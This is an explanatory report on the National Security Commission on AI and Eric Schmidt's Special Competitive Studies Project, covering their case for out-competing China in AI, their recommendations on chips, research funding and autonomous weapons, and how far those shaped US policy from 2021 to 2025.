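# The National Security Commission on AI and the Special Competitive Studies Project: The Case for Winning an AI Race with China

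## The commission, its successor and the people behind them

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was an independent US federal commission that advised the President and Congress on AI from 2018 to 2021. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Days after the commission closed, Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private non-profit, to continue and widen its work. The leaders of both have argued that the United States and China are competing for leadership in AI, that the United States could lose, and that the federal government has to organise itself to win.

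### China's plan and the response in Washington

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) published an English version, *Full Translation*, within two weeks. The plan called for China's AI to be level with the most advanced in the world by 2020, for some of its AI technologies to lead the world by 2025, and for China to be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The core AI industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and a trillion by 2030.

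The drafters wanted to build "China's first-mover advantage", meaning the lasting benefit of developing or adopting a technology first. They presented this partly as a response to the major developed countries, which they said had already made AI a national strategy. They also acknowledged that China, though second in the world in scientific papers and patents on AI, lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers.

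In the *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, which opens the commission's 2021 final report, Schmidt and Work wrote that they took seriously China's ambition to surpass the United States "within a decade".

Washington had begun to react long before that. AIwire's *U.S. Forms AI Brain Trust* (2018) describes calls for a formal American strategy while China and other countries were putting billions into research. The Trump administration responded in May 2018 by forming a committee of senior science officials. "We cannot be passive," said Michael Kratsios, then the deputy chief technology officer. The Pentagon set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to get AI into use faster across the armed services.

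### What Congress created

Congress created NSCAI through section 1051 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019, one of the yearly laws that set US defence policy. The President signed the act on 13 August 2018. According to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, Representatives Jim Langevin, a Democrat, and Elise Stefanik, a Republican, led the effort.

EPIC's *Index of Exhibits* (2020), a set of court papers from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group that sued the commission, contains the commission's founding terms. Congress asked how the United States could speed up its work on AI and related technologies to meet the country's security and defence needs. The subjects it listed included competitiveness, how to keep a technological advantage, research funding, the workforce, ethics, the laws of war and the danger that military AI could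 escalate a conflict. The commissioners could therefore examine risk, but the law set American advantage as an aim from the start, and their job was to work out how to achieve it.

The commission was an independent body in the executive branch, with up to $10 million from the defence budget and a staff of about 20, some on loan from the military and other agencies. The Secretary of Defense chose two of its 15 members and the Secretary of Commerce chose one. The senior Republican and senior Democrat on each of six congressional committees chose the other twelve.

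Inside Defense, a trade publication, traced who picked whom. Mac Thornberry, the Republican who then chaired the House Armed Services Committee, appointed Schmidt, who was still a technical adviser to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and already chaired a Pentagon advisory board on innovation. Senator Jack Reed, a Democrat, appointed Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who became vice chair. Four members were executives at large technology companies:

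| Commissioner | Post at the time | Appointed by |
|---|---|---|
| Safra Catz | Chief executive of Oracle | Rep. Devin Nunes (Republican) |
| Andy Jassy | Chief executive of Amazon Web Services | Rep. Greg Walden (Republican) |
| Eric Horvitz | Director of Microsoft Research Labs | Rep. Adam Smith (Democrat) |
| Andrew Moore | Head of Google Cloud AI | Department of Defense |

All four companies sell computing services, and Oracle and Amazon were fighting in court over a huge Pentagon cloud contract when Catz and Jassy joined the commission. Several other members came from defence and intelligence. Chris Darby ran In-Q-Tel, a venture fund backed by the CIA, and Gilman Louie had founded it. Jason Matheny had directed the research agency of the US intelligence services. In December 2018, after most members had been chosen, EPIC urged the committee chairs to name public-interest representatives.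 Mignon Clyburn, a former communications regulator then on a fellowship at the Open Society Foundation, probably came closest to being one.

### From first meeting to final report

The commissioners first met on 11 March 2019 in Arlington, Virginia, and split into working groups. By the summer there were four, on research, national-security uses of AI, the workforce, and international competition and cooperation. The commissioners sent Congress a four-page initial report on 31 July and an interim report on 4 November, by which time they and their staff had received more than 200 briefings, some classified. The interim report set out seven principles and 27 "initial judgements" to guide the rest of the work. *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021) records one of the checks on that work, a hearing held by a subcommittee of the House Armed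 Services Committee on 17 September 2020.

Under the original law, the commission would have closed on 1 October 2020. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 2500* (2019), a draft of the next year's defence bill, included a section to extend the commission, which eventually got one more year. It used the time to issue recommendations in batches, so that Congress could put some into law before the final report.

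The commissioners unanimously approved the final report in a public online session on 1 March 2021 and submitted it the same day (Datanami, *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress*, 2021). The central message of the report, which is about 750 pages long, was that America was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. The commissioners pressed for action on it until the commission dissolved on 1 October 2021.

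The commission's openness is disputed. In September 2019 EPIC complained that the commission had held thirteen meetings and heard more than 100 briefings "almost entirely in secret", without publishing any agendas or minutes. EPIC asked for the records, then sued. A federal court ruled in December 2019 that the commission was subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. In June 2020 the court ruled that the commission also had to follow the law on federal advisory committees, which requires open meetings.

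The preface to NSCAI's *Final Report* gives a more favorable account, describing transparency as one of the commission's two guiding principles. It lists five public sessions streamed online, more than 2,500 pages released in response to records requests and over 700 pages of drafts posted for comment. That is substantial disclosure for a body that handled classified material, but it was partly due to the lawsuit, which the preface doesn't mention.

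### The private successor

Schmidt announced SCSP on 5 October 2021, four days after the commission closed. SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021) lists a board with strong ties to the commission. Work and Thornberry both joined it. Thornberry had put Schmidt on the commission and had since left Congress. The other two members were Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense, and Nadia Schadlow, a former deputy national security adviser.

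Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, became chief executive of the new body. Much of his staff went with him, including chief of staff Michael Gable and director of operations Angela Ponmakha. Miller (2021), in *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges*, described SCSP as the same team with a new backer, since Schmidt was committing his own money. SCSP is legally a private foundation and a subsidiary of another, the Schmidt family's Fund for Strategic Innovation. SCSP (2021) announced that by the end of the month its board was meeting to review draft research plans.

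SCSP is modeled on the Special Studies Project, which Nelson Rockefeller launched in 1956 and Henry Kissinger led. That project gathered prominent thinkers during the Cold War to study the country's main problems and propose a national strategy. SCSP credits it with shaping the Eisenhower administration's policies and both parties' 1960 presidential campaigns, which suggests how much influence SCSP hopes to have. Kissinger, then 98, endorsed SCSP, saying, "We are at a similar historical moment today."

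SCSP states on its website that its mission is to make sure America can "win the techno-economic competition between now and 2030", the year of the last target in China's plan. Its staff work in six panels, on foreign policy, intelligence, defence, economy, society and future technology platforms. This scope is deliberately wider than the commission's, which covered AI and closely related technologies for national security.

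The move out of government changed whom these people answer to. Congress set the commission's questions and deadlines, and elected officials and cabinet secretaries chose its members. SCSP sets its own agenda, and its money comes from its chair, who also invests in AI companies. It has no closing date, and the records and open-meetings laws that EPIC used against the commission do not apply to a private foundation. SCSP lacks the commission's official standing, including its mandate to report to the President and Congress and its staff on loan from federal agencies.

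Schmidt justified the arrangement by saying that government "needs help" to keep up with emerging technology, and there is an obvious case for keeping an experienced team together. But the line between the public commission and the private project is easy to miss. In a later strategy paper, SCSP describes the two as a single effort, begun "originally at" the commission and continued under the new name. By October 2026, SCSP was also running its own panels with official-sounding titles, including a National Security Commission on Robotics for Advanced Manufacturing, which a reader could reasonably mistake for a creation of Congress.

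### "Race", "competition" and other terms

Critics describe the commission as an advocate of a race. Race framing here means describing AI development as a contest between the United States and China that one side will win and the other lose. An early example of this criticism is The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*, published soon after the final report. The article describes the report as a revival of Cold War talk about a weapons "gap", with China in place of the Soviet Union, and warns of an AI arms race that would pull universities and research money towards the military.

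The commissioners mostly wrote of a "competition" rather than a "race". In the letter that opens the final report, Schmidt and Work use "competition" about a dozen times and "race" once, when they say Americans should "race together with partners" towards goals such as new vaccines. On China, they wrote that "we must win the AI competition". But in *Joint Written Testimony* to two House subcommittees that March, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) spoke of "the race to research, develop, and deploy AI". Two years earlier, after the commission's second meeting, Catz had said: "There is a race on, someone is running it, and we are still stretching."

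Even without the word "race", a competition that "we must win" against a named rival fits the definition of race framing, at least where China is concerned. Catz's remark also suggests that some commissioners held this view before their two years of study. SCSP has since dropped most of the reluctance to use the word. Its website now has a section called "The Global Tech Race", and the subtitle of a 2026 report is "How America Wins the AI Diffusion Race".

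Diffusion is the spread of AI into everyday use across companies, governments and countries, as distinct from the invention of better models. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) anyone can download, run and adapt. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, from the think tank Brookings, says that many Chinese firms release open-weight models as part of a push for adoption, and that distillation accounts for only part of Chinese laboratories' progress.

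Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks, and superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in most fields. There is no agreed test for either, and SCSP has cautioned that the exact definition of AGI is still evolving.

The commission wanted tighter export controls, which are government limits on selling certain goods or technology abroad, here mainly advanced chips and the machines that make them. It stopped short of complete decoupling, Xu Klein reported in the *South China Morning Post*. Decoupling would mean cutting the research, trade and investment ties between the American and Chinese technology sectors, and the commissioners thought the United States could compete "without ending collaborative AI research".

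## The 2021 report's argument that the United States could lose to China

The commission argues in its final report that AI gives an advantage in almost every field and that early gains make later ones easier. It says that China has the means and the will to take the lead within a decade, and that the US government lacks the organisation and money to stop it. It also argues that Chinese leadership would help spread surveillance and repression, so American leaders must act now, before they know as much as they would like. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

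### What the leader would gain

NSCAI's argument starts from the premise that a machine able to perceive, judge and act faster and more accurately than a person "represents a competitive advantage in any field". In war, the commissioners expected cyberattacks, drone swarms and missiles to move too fast for people to keep up, so that defending without AI would be "an invitation to disaster". They admitted that attacks using AI had been limited so far, but predicted more, calling these "the tip of the iceberg". The argument also assumes that institutions can put AI to use once they have it. Schmidt and Work thought they could, because large companies had done it, but said the government was far from ready.

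The commissioners wrote that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages". If they are right, a country that falls behind may never catch up, whereas otherwise it can regain the lead with later effort.

The commissioners gave no example in the executive summary of a first mover whose lead had lasted, and some of what they wrote elsewhere suggests that a lead in AI might not last. Schmidt and Work described AI as "often open-source, and diffusing rapidly". In *Chapter 14* (2021), NSCAI's plan of action on protecting technology, the commissioners expected export controls on algorithms to fail because the algorithms were already so widely available. The best support for the claim that a lead would last is probably Schmidt and Work's remark that cutting-edge research needed rapidly growing amounts of computing power and data, which only a few big companies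 and powerful states might be able to afford. On that reading, the lasting advantage comes from chips, data and skilled people, which most of the recommendations concern.

### China's chances and what they would mean

The commissioners wrote in NSCAI's executive summary that China "possesses the might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States if trends do not change. They were more careful in *Chapter 9*, where they wrote that the leading indexes of AI progress generally still put the United States ahead, but that the gap is "closing quickly" and China "stands a reasonable chance" of becoming the leading centre of AI innovation in the coming decade.

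The commissioners pointed to Chinese firms' advances in language processing and facial recognition, their heavy investment in start-ups, the 5G networks they were building worldwide, and the many respected research papers coming out of China. They did not name the indexes or give the size of the gap in the published summary of the chapter. Their forecast depends on China continuing to gain at its recent pace, but catching up is usually easier than pulling ahead. China had acknowledged serious gaps in its own 2017 plan.

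In NSCAI's *Chapter 14*, the commissioners added that Chinese theft of technology cost the United States $300 billion to $600 billion a year. They cited a newspaper report quoting a senior counterintelligence official, and the figure covers all technology, not just AI. It is better evidence that China wanted to catch up than that it was about to lead in AI.

The commissioners wrote that China's progress worried them on security grounds only because China has "a single-party authoritarian regime that threatens American interests". Schmidt and Work therefore called the contest "a values competition" and described China's use of AI for surveillance and repression, at home and increasingly abroad, as a chilling precedent.

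It is less clear that Chinese leadership in AI would cause such practices to spread, or that American leadership would prevent it. A Chinese firm can sell surveillance systems without having the world's best AI. American firms could also contribute to the problem, and the commissioners wanted those that sold high-end AI chips to China to certify that buyers would not use them for human rights abuses such as mass surveillance.

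### A government that was not ready

The report's evidence is strongest on the United States' own shortcomings. Federal spending on research and development had fallen to 0.7% of GDP by 2018, from a peak above 2%. Officials talked about a global competition for talent while tightening visa rules for skilled workers. A 2018 law required the Department of Commerce to list the emerging and foundational technologies that needed export controls, but by March 2021 it had not listed any. The expert committee meant to advise the department did not meet between June 2018 and May 2020.

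Readers can check these specific failures, but the failures don't show how far the government's performance determines who wins a contest in which private companies do much of the work. The commissioners noted that federal funding was small compared with commercial investment, and took this as a reason for the government to spend more.

Schmidt and Work justified acting under uncertainty by citing Henry Kissinger's dilemma that leaders have the most room to act when they know the least, and have often lost the chance by the time they know enough. The dilemma is real, but it doesn't show which action to take. Someone who feared AI accidents more than a Chinese lead in AI could use it to argue for early limits on the technology.

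### The recommendations and their cost

Schmidt and Work asked for $40 billion to expand federal AI research and open it to more people, which they called "a modest down payment". They expected hundreds of billions in federal spending in the following years. The commissioners described the detailed figures in NSCAI's *Appendix E* as initial estimates.

| Recommendation | Amount |
|---|---|
| Non-defence AI research | $2 billion in fiscal 2022, doubling each year to $32 billion in 2026 |
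| Pentagon AI research | $8 billion a year |
| Grants for chip factories | $15 billion in total |
| Chip research, packaging and a national semiconductor centre | $19 billion over five years |
| A second National Defense Education Act | $8.2 billion, once |
| Digital Service Academy | $40 million to start |
| Civilian digital reserve | $16 million a year |
| Technology Competitiveness Council | $2 million a year |

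The American Institute of Physics reported the Pentagon's $8 billion as a level to reach by 2025, although annual funding starts in fiscal 2022 according to a general note in the appendix. Adding the $8 billion to the $32 billion for civilian research gives $40 billion, which is probably where the headline figure comes from. The $35 billion that Schmidt and Work wanted for domestic chipmaking was not all for factories. The chip items in the appendix add up to $34 billion, and less than half of that is for factory grants.

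The boldest request, in NSCAI's *Chapter 11* (2021), was to increase spending on civilian AI research 32-fold in six years, from about $1 billion in fiscal 2020. The commissioners hoped this would slow the movement of professors and graduate students into industry, and they wanted shared computing and data so that researchers outside the largest companies could do serious research. A new National Technology Foundation, with a budget reaching $20 billion a year, would help turn laboratory results into products. The plan called for $16 billion in non-defence spending in fiscal 2025, but the government spent roughly $3.3 billion, according to CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*.

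The commissioners wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. For the Pentagon, this meant common digital infrastructure, staff who understood the technology, faster purchasing, and giving up weapons of little use in a war fought with AI. They saw the shortage of skilled people as the greatest obstacle. An academy would train current and future government employees, and a reserve would recruit experts from industry and universities. Changes to visas and green cards would bring in more skilled immigrants and make it easier for them to change jobs.

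The Vice President would chair the Technology Competitiveness Council. Several White House bodies already handled security, economic and science policy, but only the President or Vice President could settle conflicts between them. The council would settle those conflicts and write a national technology strategy. The commissioners said they did not want a state-directed economy, though the government would have had a much larger role in choosing and funding technologies.

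### Staying two chip generations ahead

The commissioners wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in the most advanced chips, and they expected spending and restrictions to work together toward that goal.

Each new generation of chip manufacturing, also called a node, fits more transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, into the same area. The industry labels generations in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer ones, so 5nm follows 7nm, though the labels no longer measure any part of the chip. A newer chip does more computing for the same electricity, which matters for AI because training a large model takes so much of both. Leading manufacturers were bringing out a new generation every two or three years, so a two-generation lead meant roughly four to six years.

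Schmidt and Work acknowledged that the United States no longer made the most sophisticated chips, and that a single plant in Taiwan, 110 miles across the water from China, produced the vast majority of them. A Chinese blockade or invasion could have cut the United States off from the chips its AI depended on, however advanced China's own factories were. Schmidt and Work compared this with a recent shortage of ordinary chips, which had cost one American carmaker an estimated $2.5 billion. Factory grants and a tax credit were meant to bring advanced production back to the United States.

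The other half of the plan was to slow China down, and the commissioners focused on the machines that make chips. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains why this could work. The United States and its allies had an advantage at nearly every step of advanced chipmaking, while Chinese factories were several generations behind. None of the largest or most sophisticated makers of chipmaking equipment was in China.

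The commissioners mainly wanted to restrict exports of two kinds of lithography machine, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines were the only ones that could mass-produce chips at 5nm or possibly below. Argon fluoride (ArF) immersion machines, an older type, could make chips at 28nm, and the better ones could go below 16nm. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of EUV machines, and ASML and Nikon of Japan make the ArF immersion type, so American controls alone would have left large gaps. The commissioners wanted the American, Dutch and Japanese governments to refuse by default any licence to export either type to China, along with specialised parts such as mirrors and light sources.

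Chinese factories would struggle to make the newest generations of chips without EUV machines. They would also find it harder to make somewhat older chips without ArF immersion machines and parts to repair the ones they had. Meanwhile, the United States and its partners would move on to 3nm chips and beyond. Washington had already pressed the Netherlands in 2019 to block the sale of a single EUV machine to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. The contract expired before delivery, but the Dutch government had not said what it would do about future sales.

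The commissioners rejected broad controls on ordinary chips because they thought these would badly hurt American chipmakers. For advanced AI chips sold to China, they asked for certificates about the chips' use and quarterly sales reports rather than a ban. Controls on chipmaking equipment would reduce its makers' sales, since China had bought 29% of the world's imports of it between 2014 and 2018. The commissioners hoped that new American factories would make up for some of those lost sales, which might also make the plan more acceptable to the Dutch and Japanese.

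The commissioners expected controls to slow competitors, "not stop them in their tracks", and wanted officials to estimate how long a rival would need to develop its own alternative. That timeline is the main uncertainty in the plan. China was already spending heavily on its own chip industry, and losing access to foreign machines would give it a stronger reason to continue. If the first controls failed, they suggested looking at other equipment that only allied firms could supply.

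### Limits on the rivalry

The commissioners proposed "targeted disentanglement" instead of full decoupling, cutting ties only in sectors critical to national security. They thought a wider break would hurt Americans. Between 85% and 90% of the top Chinese researchers who came to US universities for doctorates stayed in the country after graduating, so sending them away would have helped China. The commissioners did want special visa reviews for researchers with links to foreign military or intelligence institutions. They also proposed a regular, high-level dialogue with China on emerging technologies, partly to find joint projects on problems such as climate change.

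In *Chapter 4*, NSCAI asked the United States to declare publicly that only a human can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. No one could verify such promises, but the commissioners thought they would still help, because a country that trusts its rivals not to automate their launch decisions has less reason to automate its own. They were unsure that Russia and China would agree. Russia had reportedly built a "dead hand" system to automate launch authorisation, and Chinese participants in unofficial talks had been reluctant to commit. The proposal covered only the decision to launch, and NSCAI accepted in a footnote that AI should help with early warning and with checking for false alarms.

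The commissioners also wanted talks on crisis stability, or keeping a confrontation from turning into a war that neither side intended. AI could make this harder by speeding up combat and leaving less time to de-escalate. The United States already had a suitable dialogue with Russia. China had resisted one for nearly a decade, though the commissioners saw signs of new interest.

### Reliability and general AI

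The commissioners worried about unreliable AI mainly because it could hinder adoption. They wrote that if systems often failed or behaved unpredictably, leaders would not adopt them, operators would not use them and Congress would not pay for them. To build "justified confidence" in AI, they wanted better testing, research on security and a senior official responsible for AI in each agency critical to national security. Their research priorities included systems that resist deliberate attack and ways to prevent AI systems from causing unexpected harm when they work together.

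General AI was a small part of the report's argument. The commissioners set out the argument in the executive summary without mentioning AGI. "Toward more general AI" is the last of eleven research priorities in the plan for Chapter 11, and covers abilities such as common sense, causal reasoning and applying knowledge from one task to another. The commissioners treated these as hard scientific problems worth funding, and did not discuss there what would happen if someone solved them. However, Maykish, Bajraktari and colleagues (2024) wrote in *AGI Will Arrive in Three Ways* that many on the SCSP team had followed the subject of AGI since their early days at the commission.

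### Autonomous weapons

Campaigners for human rights and arms control objected to the commission's refusal to support a global ban on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input. They warned that no one could trust fully autonomous weapons to obey the laws of war, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*. Just Security's *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons* credited the commissioners with drawing attention to the danger of unintended escalation, but argued that adding AI to such weapons increases the risks to civilians.

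The commissioners answered that properly designed and tested weapons could comply with the law, provided a human authorised their use. More accurate target recognition might save civilians, because mistaken identity is the leading cause of accidental attacks. A person would not have to approve every step, but a weapon operating for a long time in a city would need more frequent approval than one under water. The commissioners trusted the Pentagon's procedures, including a 2012 directive that requires senior officials to approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development and again before use.

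The commissioners also thought a ban on autonomous weapons would not work. Countries had been discussing these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. Checking compliance would require foreign inspectors to read the weapons' code, which no military was likely to allow. The commissioners argued that Russia and China would probably sign a treaty and then ignore it, so it would restrain only the countries that complied.

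The point about verification is strong, and campaigners would need an answer to it. But the commissioners were willing to seek nuclear promises that no one could verify, because they thought even those could be stabilising. They could have explained more fully why a similar political commitment on some autonomous weapons would be worthless, though they left room for narrower agreements, if verifiable, and recommended research on how to verify them. The claim that such weapons can be lawful depends on the words "properly designed and tested". Much of the campaigners' doubt was about whether testing can show that a weapon would be lawful to use in the confusion of a real battlefield.

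### The language of a race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge had raised a broader objection in their 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They argued that talk of a race is dangerous even if no one is racing, because it encourages developers to neglect safety and makes cooperation harder. China's 2017 plan gives this some support, since its drafters justified their targets partly by pointing to other countries' AI strategies, and the United States can cite China's plans in the same way.

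The commissioners replied, in effect, that the contest existed whatever Americans called it. They described China as "organized, resourced, and determined to win" and argued that competition would speed up innovation and still leave room for joint work. This is a fair answer to anyone who denies the rivalry, but it does little to address the worry about safety. The commissioners warned that competition could push states to use untested weapons and leave less time for human oversight. They saw this mostly as a problem with Russia and China. They relied on the Pentagon's rules to protect the United States from the same pressure, while also giving the Pentagon a deadline of 2025.

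Paul Scharre, of the think tank CNAS, thought competition in military AI was dangerous but did not consider it an arms race. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, published a few months after the final report, he argued that an arms race normally means rivals driving each other's military spending up unusually fast, and that spending on military AI was too small to qualify. The $8 billion the commission requested fits his argument, since it was only about 1% of the Pentagon's budget. Scharre worried that militaries afraid of falling behind would cut short their testing. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, raised other risks of competition when he interviewed her for CNAS (2021) in the week of the report's release. One of her main concerns was that weapons such as autonomous drones would spread much more widely. The commissioners had proposed research on preventing that, including safeguards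 against unauthorised use that the United States might even share with Russia and China.

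## How far the report shaped American policy, 2021 to 2025

The commission had a clear effect on US defence law, mostly through small changes to how the Pentagon buys AI and trains people to use it. Of its larger proposals, Congress paid for new chip factories, but nobody set up the White House council or the digital academy, and research spending fell far short of the plan. One commissioner took senior White House posts, and officials of both parties came to talk about AI much as the commissioners had. It is harder to say how much of this the commission caused, because other people were pressing for many of the same things.

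### Text that became law

The commissioners made their advice easy to adopt. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) had an appendix of ready-made legislative language, and the final report came with draft bills and executive orders.

The commission counted 19 of its recommendations in the defence act that Congress approved in December 2020, according to WIRED's *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security* (2021). One required the Pentagon to use an existing exchange programme to bring in AI staff from technology companies. Another made the head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center report directly to the deputy secretary of defense. Their adoption is the commission's best-documented success, and it came about three months before the final report.

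Defense Daily reported that the commission had about six months left after its final report to get the "low-hanging fruit" implemented, as Bajraktari put it. Langevin and Stefanik, who had led the effort to create the commission, then offered amendments to the next defence bill based on its recommendations. The House Armed Services Committee adopted all 11, by Langevin's count, in a voice vote, according to Vote Smart's *Langevin, Stefanik Amendments on Artificial Intelligence and National Security Clear Key Committee*. The committee vote doesn't show that the amendments became law.

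President Biden signed the resulting act on 27 December 2021. Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022* lists several sections close to what the commissioners had wanted:

- The Pentagon had to set targets for using AI and ways to measure progress towards them.
- It had to make it easier for its offices to sign contracts with leading AI companies.
- Generals, admirals and senior civilians would have to take courses on emerging technology within five years.
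- The federal personnel office had to create or update job categories for software, data science and similar work.

Section 247 required the Pentagon to tell Congress whether it intended to carry out each of the commission's recommendations that concerned it, and to give either a plan or a reason for refusing. People have cited Stanford HAI's summary for the claim that about 20% of all the commission's recommendations had been carried out by December 2024, but the summary contains no such count.

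Proposals to restrain the use of AI did worse that year. In late 2021 Congress was considering two: a full-time senior official for responsible AI in each national security agency and armed service, and formal assessments of the privacy and civil liberties risks of AI systems that involve Americans. Neither is among the provisions Stanford HAI listed. Ben Winters, a lawyer at EPIC, supported some of these ideas but told WIRED that the recommendations as a whole leaned towards deploying AI, and that the commissioners had failed to ask for a comprehensive privacy law.

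### What became of the larger proposals

| Recommendation | What followed by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| $35 billion for domestic chipmaking | $52 billion for chip factories and research in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 |
| Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking machines | Both governments tightened their export rules in 2023 |
| Technology Competitiveness Council | Not created |
| Digital Service Academy | Not created |
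| $16 billion for civilian AI research in fiscal 2025 | Roughly $3.3 billion |
| Shared computing for researchers | A pilot scheme, begun in January 2024 |
| $8 billion a year for Pentagon AI research | A Pentagon AI budget request of $1.8 billion for 2024 |
| Pentagon reorganisation | The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center became part of a new Chief Digital and AI Office in 2022 |

The final report could have helped to win funding for the chip subsidies, which look like the commission's biggest success, but the idea was not new. Congress had already created the subsidy programme in the defence act of December 2020, without giving it any money. Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act*, a watchdog group's investigation, concludes that Schmidt and his associates played a major role in shaping the legislation, based partly on White House meeting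 records and lobbying disclosures. If that is right, some of the influence was Schmidt's own and would have existed without the commission.

A proposal to increase research funding could become law and still fail. The CHIPS and Science Act also authorised a large increase in federal spending on basic science, but Congress had to pass a separate law to provide the money. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies*, celebrated the increase and then added, "And now we just need Congress to appropriate that funding." Eighteen months after the final report, he still described the shared computing resource as "potential".

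The proposed Technology Competitiveness Council would have cost only $2 million a year, so cost can't explain why the proposal failed. Sullivan said the administration had already built a "deep integration of domestic policy and foreign policy" into its approach, which was much of what the commissioners had wanted the council to do. A White House that believed it was already doing this work had little reason to create a new body under the Vice President.

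### The chip controls of October 2022

National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan told the commission's summit in July 2021 that he wasn't sure the stakes of "systemic rivalry" could be higher (Sullivan 2021, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the National Security Commission*). He worried about rivals who dominated critical supply chains and used them to coerce others.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies imposed what Sullivan called the most stringent technology restrictions ever placed on a major economy. He said they had forced Russia to use dishwasher chips in military equipment, and he concluded that export controls could be more than a preventive tool, since they could impose costs on an adversary and weaken its forces over time.

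Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act on 9 August 2022. It barred companies that took its subsidies from making certain investments in China. Later that month the government told Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that it would need a licence to sell its best ones in China.

At SCSP's summit in Washington on 16 September, Sullivan said the United States had long tried to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" in certain key technologies, and that this approach no longer suited the times. For advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag*, a trade column from the think tank CSIS, judged some of the speech familiar and some of it new.

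Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Commerce Department published the new rules. Companies needed a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips, or equipment for its most advanced chip factories, and officials would refuse most applications. Individual Americans also needed a licence to help those factories. Japan and the Netherlands followed with controls on chipmaking machines in 2023. The Dutch rules covered the more advanced ArF immersion machines but not the older ones, which the commissioners had also wanted to keep from China.

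Speaking to the commission's successor, Sullivan set aside a goal that sounds a lot like the commission's own. The two-generation lead was a minimum, so a larger lead was consistent with it, but it gave officials a way to tell whether the policy was working and when a control was no longer justified. "As large of a lead as possible" gives them no such limit, because any sale that helps China's chipmakers reduces the lead, however far behind they are.

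The October rules also went further on chips than the commission had advised. The commissioners had asked only for certificates and sales reports, but the rules came close to banning the best AI chips. The Biden administration's approach to chipmaking machines was much closer to the commission's plan, including the effort to bring in the Dutch and Japanese. The commission's influence is therefore most plausible for the controls on machines and less so for the controls on AI chips, which became better known.

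### Matheny and his colleagues

Jason Matheny is the clearest personal link between the commission and the controls. He was a commissioner and the founding director of CSET, which had studied how to restrict chipmaking equipment. He held several senior White House roles from March 2021, the month the commission published its final report, until June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). He later became chief executive of RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the government.

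While working at the White House, Matheny hired Ben Buchanan from CSET under a law that lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities. The news site Semafor called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the chip restrictions. Tarun Chhabra, another White House technology adviser, had also worked at CSET. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, cites a WIRED report that credits this group with the key work on the restrictions.

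Matheny left the White House four months before the rules came out, but he could have helped prepare them. His influence is also hard to credit to the commission, because he would have brought the same ideas from CSET. Buchanan and Chhabra were not commissioners. The people who worked on the controls are better evidence for CSET's influence than for the commission's, though Matheny's roles at both make their influence hard to separate.

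CSET's own backing has drawn criticism. Between 2019 and 2021 it received $97 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main funders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, are a married couple. Moskovitz was also a major early investor in the AI company Anthropic, which later supported chip controls. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, wrote that borrowed staff might be shaping policy for their organisations' funders. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The Examiner itself pointed out that donors often support people who already agree with them. (Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as that article discloses.)

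### Two presidents, one rivalry

Sullivan told the SCSP summit that the United States faced a competitor "determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership". The commissioners had described China in much the same way, and Biden officials used the idea to justify restricting China's access to chips. In January 2025, as the administration left office, Axios reporters wrote that every private conversation with Biden's top officials had come back to China.

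Congressional Republicans welcomed the idea just as much. Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, told the 2023 SCSP summit that he was always impressed by the project's "actionable concepts" for keeping America's military and technological advantages (Gallagher 2023, *Chairman Gallagher's Virtual Remarks on the Threat of the CCP's Critical Technology*).

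Donald Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office. On the same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which alarmed many Americans because it came close to matching the best American models. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said R1 showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke an order that "hamstrung" American companies.

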